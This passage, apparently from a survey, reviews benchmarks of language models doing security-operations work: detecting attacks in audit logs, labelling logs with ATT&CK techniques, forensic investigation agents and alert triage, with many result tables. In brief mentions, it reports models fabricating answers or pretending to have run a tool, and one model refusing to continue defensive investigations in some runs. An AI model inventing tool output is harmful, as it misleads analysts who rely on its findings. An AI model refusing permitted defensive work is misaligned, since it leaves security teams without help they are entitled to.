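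The data may also be easier. *HIDBench* (2026) gives models no attack-free logs to compare with, yet the frontier models it tested had an average precision of 0.89 on DARPA-E3 and a false-positive rate of 0.008%. In its tests, proprietary frontier models also did better than open-weight ones, especially where an attack was mixed in with a lot of normal activity.

SHIELD's headline scores on a third collection, ATLASv2, are too high, because for several recordings they match the best result among the four language models that Sun and colleagues tried. A company would have to choose its model before knowing which events were attacks. In the m6 recording, the headline figure of 877 out of 1,083 attack events is from Llama 3.3 70B, while DeepSeek-R1, the system's default, found 40. That gap exaggerates the difference between the models, because 770 of those events share a single command line,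 the one that starts Firefox.

One of the false alarms began with a reasonable suspicion about certutil, a Windows program for managing security certificates. Certutil can also download files, and attackers often use it for that because it is already on the machine. In one recording, DeepSeek-R1 correctly described a real attack, but it also noticed that certutil had fetched a file from an outside address and saved it as `ywm.exe`. It judged the file malicious, along with everything else certutil had done, but the answer key lists `ywm.exe` as benign.

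Many analysts would have escalated that download too, since the command fetched `servert.exe` from a bare network address and put it in the Windows folder under another name. The model's written reasoning is more worrying, because it mentions that the model's instructions had already listed certutil downloads as a sign of attack. Those hints seem to have come from step 3, so step 6 partly confirmed an earlier guess by the same model.

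Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, deal with over-suspicion more directly. They read the published reports of an earlier system, OCR-APT, which used GPT-4o mini from 2024. OCR-APT had described `vmstat`, which displays memory use, as reconnaissance, and `lsof`, which lists open files, as possible data theft. Both commands are routine on the FreeBSD server in question.

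Their own system, ANCHOR, gives the model a record of what each program normally does on that network. It also keeps a running case file of only the findings that the model rates highly suspicious. Given only the filtered logs, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, found 7 of the 16 known traces of the attack on CADETS. With the record of normal behaviour and the case file as well, it found 14. The number of traces it placed in the right stage of the attack rose from 2 to 6, still a minority. Processing a day of logs cost $0.67.

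The model at first rated `vmstat` as suspicious here too, but dropped that rating after a second look at the record. This safeguard works only for programs and files in the record. If a suspicious log fragment includes one without an entry, ANCHOR automatically upgrades the fragment to highly suspicious, so newly installed software could set off alarms until somebody updates the record.

### From log entries to ATT&CK labels

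Once a team has found the relevant part of a log, it usually wants ATT&CK labels for it. Labelling a log is harder than labelling a written report, because the report's author has already worked out what happened.

In *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, Hans, Marsella and colleagues (2025) tried this with logs from Suricata, the network detection engine. The logs come from an exercise in which security professionals spent two days attacking a mock company network. Encryption hid the traffic's content, which left connection details and alerts. They cite GPT-4o mini, from 2024, as their language model.

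The model first groups the log entries by action. It reads them one at a time alongside a running summary of the current action, and decides whether each entry continues that action or begins a new one. For example, it might summarize hundreds of connections to different ports as "scanned the file server", then start a new group when it reaches a login attempt. A search then retrieves MITRE's descriptions of likely techniques, and the model picks the ones that fit the action, taking earlier actions into account.

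The validation was limited. An earlier method by much the same team had used a language model to label notes kept by the attackers, and Hans and colleagues compared their system's labels with those. Language models therefore produced both the output and the reference it was scored against. The comparison also covered only tactics, although the system outputs techniques. Precision was high, but this is not very hard to achieve for tactics, since someone who spends two days attacking a network will probably use most of them at some point. Recall was lower. Agreement was good on reconnaissance and lateral movement but poor on persistence, which mostly happens inside a machine, where a network sensor can't detect it.

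Lupinacci and colleagues have a much firmer answer key, because each of their 347 simulated attacks was written to demonstrate one known technique. They also removed the technique numbers from the commands so that a model couldn't copy the answer. Their results support condensing the log first. They limited gpt-oss-120b, their best local model, to 32,000 tokens of input, while the average attack produced 62,000 raw log lines:

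| Input | Too long to process | Right technique in five guesses, when it fitted | Right technique, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 57% | 38% | 16% |
| Full graph | about 50% | 69% | about 35% |
| Processes and commands only | 0% | 67% | 67% |

The full graph, with every file and network connection, was slightly more useful when it fitted. Given the compact graph, Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, identified the right technique for 91% of the attacks and the exact sub-technique for 75%. Some of this accuracy may come from memorization, because the attack scripts are public.

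More than half of the simulated attacks failed to finish, usually because a program or permission was missing. gpt-oss-120b named the technique about as reliably for these attacks as for completed ones, but it found the exact sub-technique for only 31% of them, compared with 60% of the completed ones. A team could therefore get a useful broad label for an attack that its defences had interrupted.

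Like most of the knowledge tests, these include no benign activity, so they can't measure whether a model is too suspicious. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) comes a little closer by asking three models which techniques the evidence in a sandbox report demonstrates. Their F1 was 0.71. They named some techniques for which the report contained no evidence and missed others that it plainly recorded. All three models missed masquerading, in which malware poses as something legitimate, in all 21 reports where it was a correct label.

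## Investigating incidents with forensic tools

In most of the audit-log tests, a program chose what the model would read, but an investigator also has to make that choice. Forensic tools are programs that extract readable facts from evidence such as a capture of 100,000 packets, a copy of a computer's memory or a suspicious PDF.

### One port scan, step by step

SIABENCH, a benchmark from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, runs every model as an agent in a loop. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, the March 2026 paper that introduced the benchmark, illustrates the loop with a port scan, in which someone tries a machine's ports one after another to find out which services respond.

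1. **Plan.** The model receives a short description of the incident, the name of the packet capture, some instructions for the tools and one question: did anyone scan ports, and if so, from which address? It has to write down its reasoning before every action. Here it decides to list the connection attempts with tshark, a command-line program that reads packet captures.
2. **Run a tool.** The agent opens a command shell on a Linux machine and runs the command. The output looks something like this (the ports are invented, and SYN marks a request to open a connection):

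```
172.20.10.4 -> 172.20.10.5   port 21   SYN
172.20.10.4 -> 172.20.10.5   port 22   SYN
172.20.10.4 -> 172.20.10.5   port 23   SYN
[many more lines]
```

3. **Read and summarise.** The output is too long to take in at once, so a program cuts it into five pieces. The model summarises the first piece, then updates the summary with each of the others. Its instructions for this step forbid suggestions and conclusions. The summary reports that 172.20.10.4 repeatedly tried to connect to 172.20.10.5 on many ports.
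4. **Plan again.** The model adds the summary to its history of the case. It can now run another command, submit 172.20.10.4 as the answer or give up. Then it moves on to the next question about the same incident.

A mistake at any step carries into the later steps. For example, if the summary leaves out a line, the model will plan the rest of the investigation without it.

Newer models depend less on this support. Without the summaries, GPT-4o (2024) exceeded its input limit in 11 of 25 incidents, while GPT-5 (2025) never did. GPT-5 still did better with summaries on memory dumps, where it answered 76% of questions with them and 65% without. It also did better when it received an incident's questions one at a time. Its score on network captures fell from 88% to 75% when it received them all together.

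### Rewriting the questions

SIABENCH's 25 incidents and 229 questions come from three websites where junior analysts train. Eight incidents involve network captures, seven involve memory or disk images, six involve malware, and the other four involve phishing or server logs.

The original questions often revealed part of the answer. For example, a question about which address was responsible for the port scan revealed that a scan had happened. The researchers rewrote it to first ask whether there was any evidence of scanning. They also removed hints about the type of file involved and the number of addresses to find, and dropped questions that needed outside knowledge, such as a CVE number. They renamed files and removed company names to make it harder for a model to recall a published solution.

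Rewriting a question can make it easier as well as harder. When GPT-4o mini (2024) was asked the original port-scan question about one capture, it looked at total traffic between addresses and wrongly named the target, 10.251.96.5. With the rewritten question, it counted connections by port and correctly named 10.251.96.4. Its explanation was still weak because it mainly cited 6,365 connections, most of them to port 80, whereas a port scan shows up as attempts on many ports.

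The opposite happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) searched a memory dump. The original question mentioned a PHP file, so the model searched for ".php" and found the web address. The rewritten question mentioned only "a file", so the model searched for programs and archives and found nothing.

The rewritten questions still guide the investigation. Asking whether there is evidence of port scanning prompts the model to look for it, and "yes" is a safe guess since every incident in this part of the benchmark is a real attack. The researchers accept this because they set out to test models on the work of a junior analyst, who usually investigates specific questions from someone more senior.

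### Many right answers, few finished incidents

The researchers tested 11 models. The table shows eight of them:

| Model | Released | Questions right, average per incident | Incidents fully solved, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 81.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 80.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 71.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 57.9% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 2025 | 49.3% | 1 |
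| o3-mini | 2025 | 41.1% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 23.3% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 7.0% | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered more than four-fifths of the questions correctly but left 17 incidents unfinished, because finishing an incident requires correct answers to all of its roughly nine questions. If the model had an independent 81.7% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all nine right about 16% of the time (0.817⁹), or in about four of 25 incidents.

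It actually solved eight, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer incidents. This would happen if some questions depended on others. Suppose the third question asks the model to extract a malicious PDF from a network capture, and the next two ask what the PDF does. A model that can't extract the file will probably miss all three and finish with six out of nine. Those mistakes leave only one incident unsolved, whereas three unrelated mistakes might have left three unsolved.

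Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 73% of the questions in the 17 incidents it didn't finish. That could be a useful head start for an analyst, who can supply the missing PDF and let the model continue. It is less useful to a team that wants a complete account of the attack, since the missing part may be how the intruder got in.

On the hardest incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 33% of the questions about the memory dump, 42% of those about the malware sample and 100% of those about the network capture. There was only one incident of each kind, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model handles each kind in general.

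### Where the investigations went wrong

The researchers also labelled questions by the ATT&CK tactic each was meant to uncover. Defense Evasion was still a single tactic at the time.

| Tactic | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| Exfiltration | 54% | 83% | 92% |
| Command and Control | 52% | 76% | 64% |
| Credential Access | 45% | 64% | 86% |
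| Initial Access | 57% | 71% | 67% |
| Execution | 53% | 81% | 81% |
| Defense Evasion | 51% | 74% | 74% |

Reconnaissance is easiest because scans leave regular patterns that a tool can count. Execution and Defense Evasion often require the model to decode a hidden script or take apart a program, and the 2025 models improved a lot on both. Smaller differences in the table are unreliable because the published percentages for the two newer models don't match the published question counts. For instance, the Credential Access score of 64.29% is 9 out of 14, but the benchmark lists only 11 questions on that tactic.

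Models failed by running out of turns, giving up or answering wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B used up all its turns on 63% of questions, often by running the same command repeatedly. GPT-4o gave up on 26%, typically after four or five failed attempts. The 2025 models rarely gave up, so most of their failures were confident wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wrong answers to 11% of all questions and GPT-5 to 15%, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. Wrong answers are harder to notice than a model giving up, because an analyst has to check the evidence to find them.

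Behind these failures, the researchers found five causes:

- **Wrong commands:** the model uses a tool incorrectly and gets an error or nothing useful.
- **Loops:** it repeats nearly the same command without making progress.
- **Shallow investigation:** it settles for an obvious clue, such as naming the address with the most packets as the scanner.
- **Fabrication:** it makes up an answer, or even pretends to have run a tool.
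- **Question dependency:** it lacks something that an earlier question should have produced.

The paper ranks the causes for each model but does not report how often each occurred. Fabrication was among the top three only for o3-mini and the two smaller Llama models. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main causes were question dependency and wrong commands. The better models therefore mostly avoided inventing evidence, but a single wrong command could still make a whole line of inquiry fail.

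Repeat runs can also differ because one wrong command can change everything after it. The researchers ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on every task, with the temperature at zero. Average scores were fairly stable, although GPT-4o's varied more on medium and hard tasks. The models did not always use the same commands for similar questions. The researchers did not repeat this test with the 2025 models.

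The SIABENCH study checked for contamination by testing some models on challenges published after their training cutoffs. On seven such network incidents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41 of 68 questions (60%) and GPT-4o answered 25 (37%), compared with averages of 69% and 51% on SIABENCH's own network incidents. The study concludes that contamination had little effect, but some memorisation could also explain the drops of 9 and 14 points, or the new challenges may have been harder.

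GPT-5, which has a later cutoff, was tested on four other challenges and answered 17 of 20 questions. GPT-4o answered 15 of the same 20, twice its success rate on the earlier seven challenges, so these four were probably easy. They provide little evidence about how GPT-5 would handle a difficult new incident.

### Alerts with a packet capture attached

SIABENCH separately tests alert triage. The model receives an alert from Snort or Suricata and a capture of about 10,000 packets, and decides whether the alert is a true or false positive. In one example, the alert reports a port scan *from* port 88 of a machine. Windows networks use that port for logins, so the "scan" could be a login server replying to its users. The model can check this in the capture.

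The alerts come from two public data sets, TII-SSRC-23 and CIC-IDS2017:

| Model | TII: attacks recognised | TII: false alerts recognised | CIC: attacks recognised | CIC: false alerts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

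GPT-5 was right on 98 of 100 alerts in the first set and, as mentioned earlier, 34 of 35 in the second. It recognised all 80 false alerts in the first set, which is the more impressive part of that result, but a model with a false-positive rate of 3% would also do this about one time in eleven.

Each of the four models missed one of the five attacks in the second set, so their accuracy on this set differs only because of false alerts. With so few attacks, one miss is compatible with an underlying false-negative rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

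The task may also have been easier because the researchers separated benign from malicious traffic before running the detectors. A model could often succeed by checking whether the capture contained any attack, but on a real network, a false alert can fire during a genuine intrusion. Other benchmarks supply different evidence and a different mix of alerts, which is one reason their triage results differ so much.

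### Following a chain through a log database

A packet capture is one file, but a company's SIEM may hold dozens of tables, and the investigator has to know which to search. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests this using logs from Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its security products. The logs fill 57 tables and record eight simulated attacks modelled on real ones.

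A program generates the questions from a graph. The nodes are alerts and the accounts, computers, files and addresses that appear in them. A line joins each alert to everything that appears in it, so two alerts about the same account are two steps apart. The program picks a starting alert and a final alert, and a language model writes a question that describes the starting alert and asks for something connected to the final one. The shortest path between the two alerts becomes the reference solution. This method produced 589 test questions and would also work on another company's alerts.

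One question describes a login from an anonymous address, 170.54.121.63, and asks for the identifier of the account involved in a suspicious email rule. (Intruders create such rules to hide or forward a victim's messages.) The reference solution finds the user in the login records, then looks up the account's identifier. GPT-4o took 16 steps:

1. It listed the tables and searched the login records by time, but guessed the wrong column name and got an error.
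2. It looked up the column names and searched for the exact second of the login, which returned nothing.
3. It widened the search to the whole day and found the user.
4. It followed that user through two email tables to a particular message, and from the message to an alert.
5. It found an account identifier attached to the alert several times, and submitted it.

GPT-4o's answer was correct and earned full marks. But the alert it reached was about a click on a malicious link, and it found no record of the email rule. It assumed that the same account was involved in both. A human supervisor would probably want evidence for that assumption.

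Agents that give a wrong final answer can earn partial credit if GPT-4o judges that the submitted text contains any of the intermediate findings. The finding just before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4², or 0.16, and so on. An agent that submitted the right user with the wrong identifier would score 0.4. It would score nothing if it had found the user but left it out of its answer, or if it ran out of steps. The published scores fit these values, although the printed algorithm would give a full point for the finding just before the answer.

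The judge is also fairly lenient. It gives full marks to an agent that submits two addresses if one is right, because the security experts Wu and colleagues consulted considered such an answer useful. People checked 163 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them.

| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.293 |
| o4-mini, best in the first version of the paper | April 2025 | 0.368 |
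| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | August 2025 | 0.562 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, best in the 2026 version | November 2025 | 0.606 |

The best score rose by almost two-thirds between the two versions of the paper. Microsoft (2025) published the GPT-5 result and found that the model did nearly 19% worse on a lower reasoning setting. It also noted that GPT-5 roughly matched the best older technique, at 56.3%. That comparison makes the older technique look better than it is, because the technique gave GPT-4o up to three tries at each question and used the answer key, which a security team would not have, to decide when it needed another.

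Much of the difficulty lies in using the database. Across models, the share of queries that returned something useful correlated with the score at 0.86. In a test with GPT-4o and at most 15 steps, the average score was 0.26 with all the tables and 0.46 with only the alert tables, because there were fewer wrong places to look and the questions came from those tables. When Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables to imitate an undetected attack, the score fell to 0.21.

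The models also had trouble stopping at the right point. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini tended to answer more of the questions but were right less often. o4-mini and GPT-4o scored about the same with five steps, but o4-mini gained much more from extra steps, reaching 0.37 with 25 steps compared with about 0.3 for GPT-4o.

### Models from 2026

By mid-2026, the best models could answer nearly all the questions in a well-known training exercise. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, used Boss of the SOC, a competition from the SIEM company Splunk about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Agents searched the logs in Splunk and could make a few outside lookups. Each of the 31 questions was worth a set number of points, and a wrong answer revealed a hint that cost some of them. These are the results from July 2026, with three runs per question:

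| Model | Share of points | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 603 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 1,567 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 1,357 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 309 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 1,481 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.0% | 4,450 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash made seven times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8 but scored 21 points lower. Doubling its budget raised its score by less than one point. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that choosing searches well matters more than running many. Claude Fable 5 made the fewest calls, but it refused to continue in 5 of its 93 runs even though the work was defensive. These refusals may have lowered its score.

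For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent was given the relevant findings from earlier questions, so an early mistake could not carry over into those answers. These scores therefore don't show that models can reliably work through a series of dependent questions. The exercise has also been public since 2017, and some models could still produce many of the answers when the researchers took away the tools, presumably from memory.

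Agents perform much worse without such help. A later update to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a 2026 benchmark in which agents must find the times of malicious events in raw Windows logs, without hints. Frontier models failed badly at it.

*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines where long investigations fail. An agent has to reconstruct an attack as an ordered list of steps and cite the log records that support each one. The 69 test cases are clean, noisy and nearly raw versions of 23 source recordings, which include all eight ExCyTIn attacks. The best of six models reconstructed only 39.6% of the 849 steps without an error.

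The models often found evidence and then failed to use it:

| Model | Relevant evidence the agent saw | Relevant evidence it cited for a step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72% | 34% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67% | 60% |

The two smaller models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 32B, most often failed by leaving out evidence they had already seen. The larger models more often cited the evidence but put the steps in the wrong order. Strict scoring may partly explain these ordering errors, because GPT-5.5 put at least 83% of comparable pairs of steps in the right order in every group of cases. Order still matters in an investigation, because an administrator's password change is probably routine if it came before the break-in but could be the intruder's work if it came just afterwards.

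Searching for longer did not solve this. When Liu and colleagues raised GLM-5.2's limit from 15 turns to 25, it retrieved more of the evidence but ordered the attack's steps less reliably and used about 40% more tokens. Requiring the model to keep better records helped more. In a test on 12 cases, GLM-5.2 left 31% of the evidence it retrieved out of its final account when it could only search. That share fell to 5% when it also had to maintain a draft account of the attack, with evidence attached to each step and a check for unsupported claims.

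## Deciding whether to close an alert

Every alert investigation ends with a decision to escalate or close the alert. An analyst spends a few minutes on a false alarm, but once a model closes an alert, people may never look at it again.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this decision in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a simulated company network through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM whose rules raised alerts as they would on a live network. An agent starts with one alert and no other evidence. It can search for related alerts, follow an address or a username, count events and look for unusual spikes, and it must then escalate or dismiss the alert.

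Of the sample's 1,247 alerts, 225 match events that the attackers caused. The other 1,022 are benign, and most of them report successful logins to a mail server, encrypted connections or generic intrusion warnings. The main tests, published in October 2026, used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They are therefore better evidence about how to organise an investigation than about what the newest models can do.

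### Five methods with the same model

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of using a model with tools:

- Direct-Prompt: the model reads the alert, makes up to three searches and answers.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and searching, so that each result guides the next search.
- Self-Consistency: the model runs three separate ReAct investigations, and the majority verdict wins.
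- Self-Refine: the model investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe): the model investigates, writes questions that would check its verdict, answers them and revises.

The counts below follow from the published rates. The last row is a program that dismisses every alert.

| Method | Attack alerts dismissed, of 225 | Benign alerts escalated, of 1,022 | Accuracy | F1 |
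|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 92.6% | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 89.5% | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 90.0% | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 85.6% | 0.550 |
| CoVe | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 81.8% | 0.371 |
| Dismiss everything | 225 (100%) | 0 | 82.0% | 0 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best. It was right about 134 attack alerts and 1,021 benign ones, or 1,155 of 1,247, an accuracy of about 93%. Its accuracy was high even though it dismissed two in five attack alerts, because benign alerts make up 82% of the sample and it got nearly all of them right. CoVe used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and was slightly less accurate than the program that dismisses every alert.

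These models tended to dismiss alerts, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged most of the benign chunks in the audit-log tests. How readily a model raises an alarm evidently depends a lot on the task and the prompt.

Dismissing an attack alert does not necessarily mean missing the attack. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from attempts to guess the names of folders on a web server and 94 from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. An analyst who received a few of the alerts from either activity could have found the rest. The answer key counts every dismissed attack alert as an error, but some of the dismissals are defensible, since a company whose website is scanned every day might choose to ignore requests that its server refused.

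### What an empty search proves

The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

A search can return nothing because the network was quiet, or because the agent searched the wrong hour or looked for a web address that appears only once in the logs. Together, the five methods made 1,148 dismissals after retrieving nothing, and 211 of these (18%) were of alerts that came from attacks. Attack alerts also make up 18% of the whole sample, so these dismissals were no more reliable than dismissing alerts at random.

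ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results, so more searching didn't reliably help. This correlation doesn't prove that the empty results caused the wrong verdicts, because an attack that leaves few traces may be harder to recognise anyway. Still, ReAct and Direct-Prompt performed similarly on the 120 attack alerts where both found records, escalating 79 and 85 respectively.

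ALERT-BENCH accepts only two verdicts, so an agent that finds nothing can't answer that it doesn't know. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) allowed a third verdict, "uncertain", in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They invented an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with logs from a web server under attack. They tested GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, all from 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, running each model 100 times.

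No model called the activity malicious in any run when given only an overview of the network alerts. GPT-5 mini always answered "uncertain", and Gemma always answered "benign". When the models could choose searches from a prepared list, between 81% and 100% of runs reached the right verdict, aided by evidence such as 286 failed logins to one account. But GPT-5 mini also answered "uncertain" in every run on logs from a quiet period, which would leave all the work to an analyst. The 100 runs repeat a single attack, so they show how consistently each model handles that case but little about how it handles others.

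### Self-review and the search before a dismissal

Asking a model to check its own work made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and CoVe corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of its 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new records since its first verdict, so it was usually reaching a different conclusion from the same evidence. CoVe's review reduced the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67.

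The agents also didn't search harder before closing an alert, although nobody else will check that decision. The number of searches before a dismissal was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation. In four of the five methods, fewer searches returned records before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Part of that gap may come from differences between the alerts. ReAct's dismissals were mostly of mail logins, encrypted connections and generic intrusion warnings, while its escalations were mostly of web scans, and the logs may contain more information about the scans. However, none of the methods required a fuller search before dismissal.

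### AIDA, step by step

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these habits. It divides the work between three roles played by a language model and one ordinary program:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round.
2. The Executor, the ordinary program, runs each search and adds the result to a shared record that no role can edit afterwards. It marks a search that found nothing differently from one that failed to run.
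3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the evidence for it. If it has used all five searches, it has to commit at this point.
4. The Adversary receives the alert, the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for something important that is missing.
5. The Judge weighs both sides. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss, it needs a positive reason to think the activity is harmless, or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert. It can also order another round, up to a total of three.

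In one case, a user logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from an address inside the company. The Strategist called this an attack, with 0.95 confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary objected that the record contained no failed login and no outside address, and that mail programs often reconnect this way. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

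With GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.958. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. Each alert cost about 11 cents, or about $1,100 a day for a SOC with 10,000 daily alerts. The cheapest of the five methods cost 1.6 cents per alert.

The debate between the roles reduced false alarms but not missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly cancelling the escalation of a benign alert, which cut false alarms from 43 to 12. The Judge never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of an attack, so the Strategist had already found all 218 attack alerts that AIDA caught.

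Tests with parts of AIDA removed agree with this. They used 300 of the alerts, including 54 from attacks:

| Version | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, no Judge | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge, no Adversary | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

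The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. False alarms rose when the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge. This was the only clear effect of removing a role, and the other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the improvement over the five earlier methods therefore seems to come from the Strategist. Its instructions are to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and to try other search terms when a search finds little. They also state that for a scan, the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation, and it never reached a verdict on an attack alert without retrieving at least one record. The study didn't test ReAct or Direct-Prompt with the same instructions, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

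AIDA's results also depend on the model. On the same 300 alerts, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model from February 2026, matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 0.717 and missed 21 of the 54 attack alerts. Gemma 4 31B, from 2026, caught all 54 attacks but raised 31 false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 0.098, and extra rounds made it worse because they corrected 18 verdicts but turned 33 correct ones wrong.

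### A lookup that beats the agents

Every Wazuh alert carries the number of the rule that raised it. Two rules for web-server errors, 31101 and 31151, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the benign ones. A program could escalate those two numbers, dismiss everything else and score

F1 = (2 × 220) ÷ (2 × 220 + 0 false alarms + 5 missed attacks) ≈ 0.99

That is better than AIDA's 0.958, and the program needs no language model or searches. Of the five remaining attack alerts, three appear to come from a scan of network services and two from an intruder gaining administrator rights. AIDA caught one of the five.

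Tsegai and colleagues point out that the attack alerts concentrate in these two rules, but they don't compare AIDA with a lookup or list the issue among the study's limitations. They left out trained classifiers on the grounds that these need labelled data from the same network. Leaving out the lookup can be defended in a similar way, because picking the two rules requires knowing which alerts were attacks, and on another network the same rules might mostly fire on broken links.

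AIDA's score is weak evidence that it weighs what it retrieves, because a model that simply escalated web errors and dismissed everything else would do just as well. The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, which may have taught it something close to this distinction. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because they treat 220 alerts from two bursts of scanning as independent.

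The benchmark provides stronger evidence that the five earlier methods fail. Their agents dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts, even though they could read the rule number in every alert.

A second, harder test of AIDA used recordings from a different simulated network, where the attackers also uploaded a web shell, cracked passwords and stole data. With the same instructions, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised 2 false alarms among 317 benign ones. This is the best evidence that the design works beyond the alerts it was adjusted on, although with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The paper doesn't fully break down this network's alerts by rule number, so a lookup might do well there too.

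Simple scoring is a serious alternative to using a language model. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranks alerts with a formula instead. An alert gets more points if its rule is severe or rarely fires, if many alerts or many kinds of alert hit the same machine at about the same time, and if it doesn't recur on a regular schedule. Across eight data sets, a randomly chosen real alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone. One of the eight is AIT-ADS, the source of ALERT-BENCH's labelling method. Uetz and colleagues suggest their scoring as a baseline for systems built on language models, and adding such a baseline would make ALERT-BENCH more informative.

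### Why other benchmarks report fewer missed attacks

GPT-5 was right about nearly every alert in SIABENCH's triage test. Error rates show the contrast with ALERT-BENCH more clearly than accuracy does. The table also includes *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a test from Amazon Web Services.

| Benchmark and system | Evidence | Attacks among the alerts | Attack alerts dismissed | Benign alerts escalated |
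|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1, Direct-Prompt | Agent searches a SIEM | 18% | 40.4% | 0.1% |
| ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1, AIDA | Agent searches a SIEM | 18% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| SIABENCH, GPT-5 (2025) | Packet capture supplied | 41% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SIABENCH, GPT-4o mini (2024) | Packet capture supplied | 41% | 14.5% | 42.5% |
| SIR-Bench, model not named | Agent searches cloud logs | 60% | 2.9% | 26.6% |

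The difference between the models is probably not the main reason for the gap. GPT-4o mini is older and weaker than GPT-4.1, yet it dismissed a much smaller share of attack alerts on SIABENCH than GPT-4.1 did with any of the five ordinary methods on ALERT-BENCH. GPT-4o mini was also much more likely to raise an alarm, which helped keep that share low.

How the model gets its evidence probably matters more. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* supplies the relevant packet capture, so a model may search that file badly but can't search the wrong place entirely. On ALERT-BENCH, the model must also find the right records, and many of the worst errors followed searches that found none.

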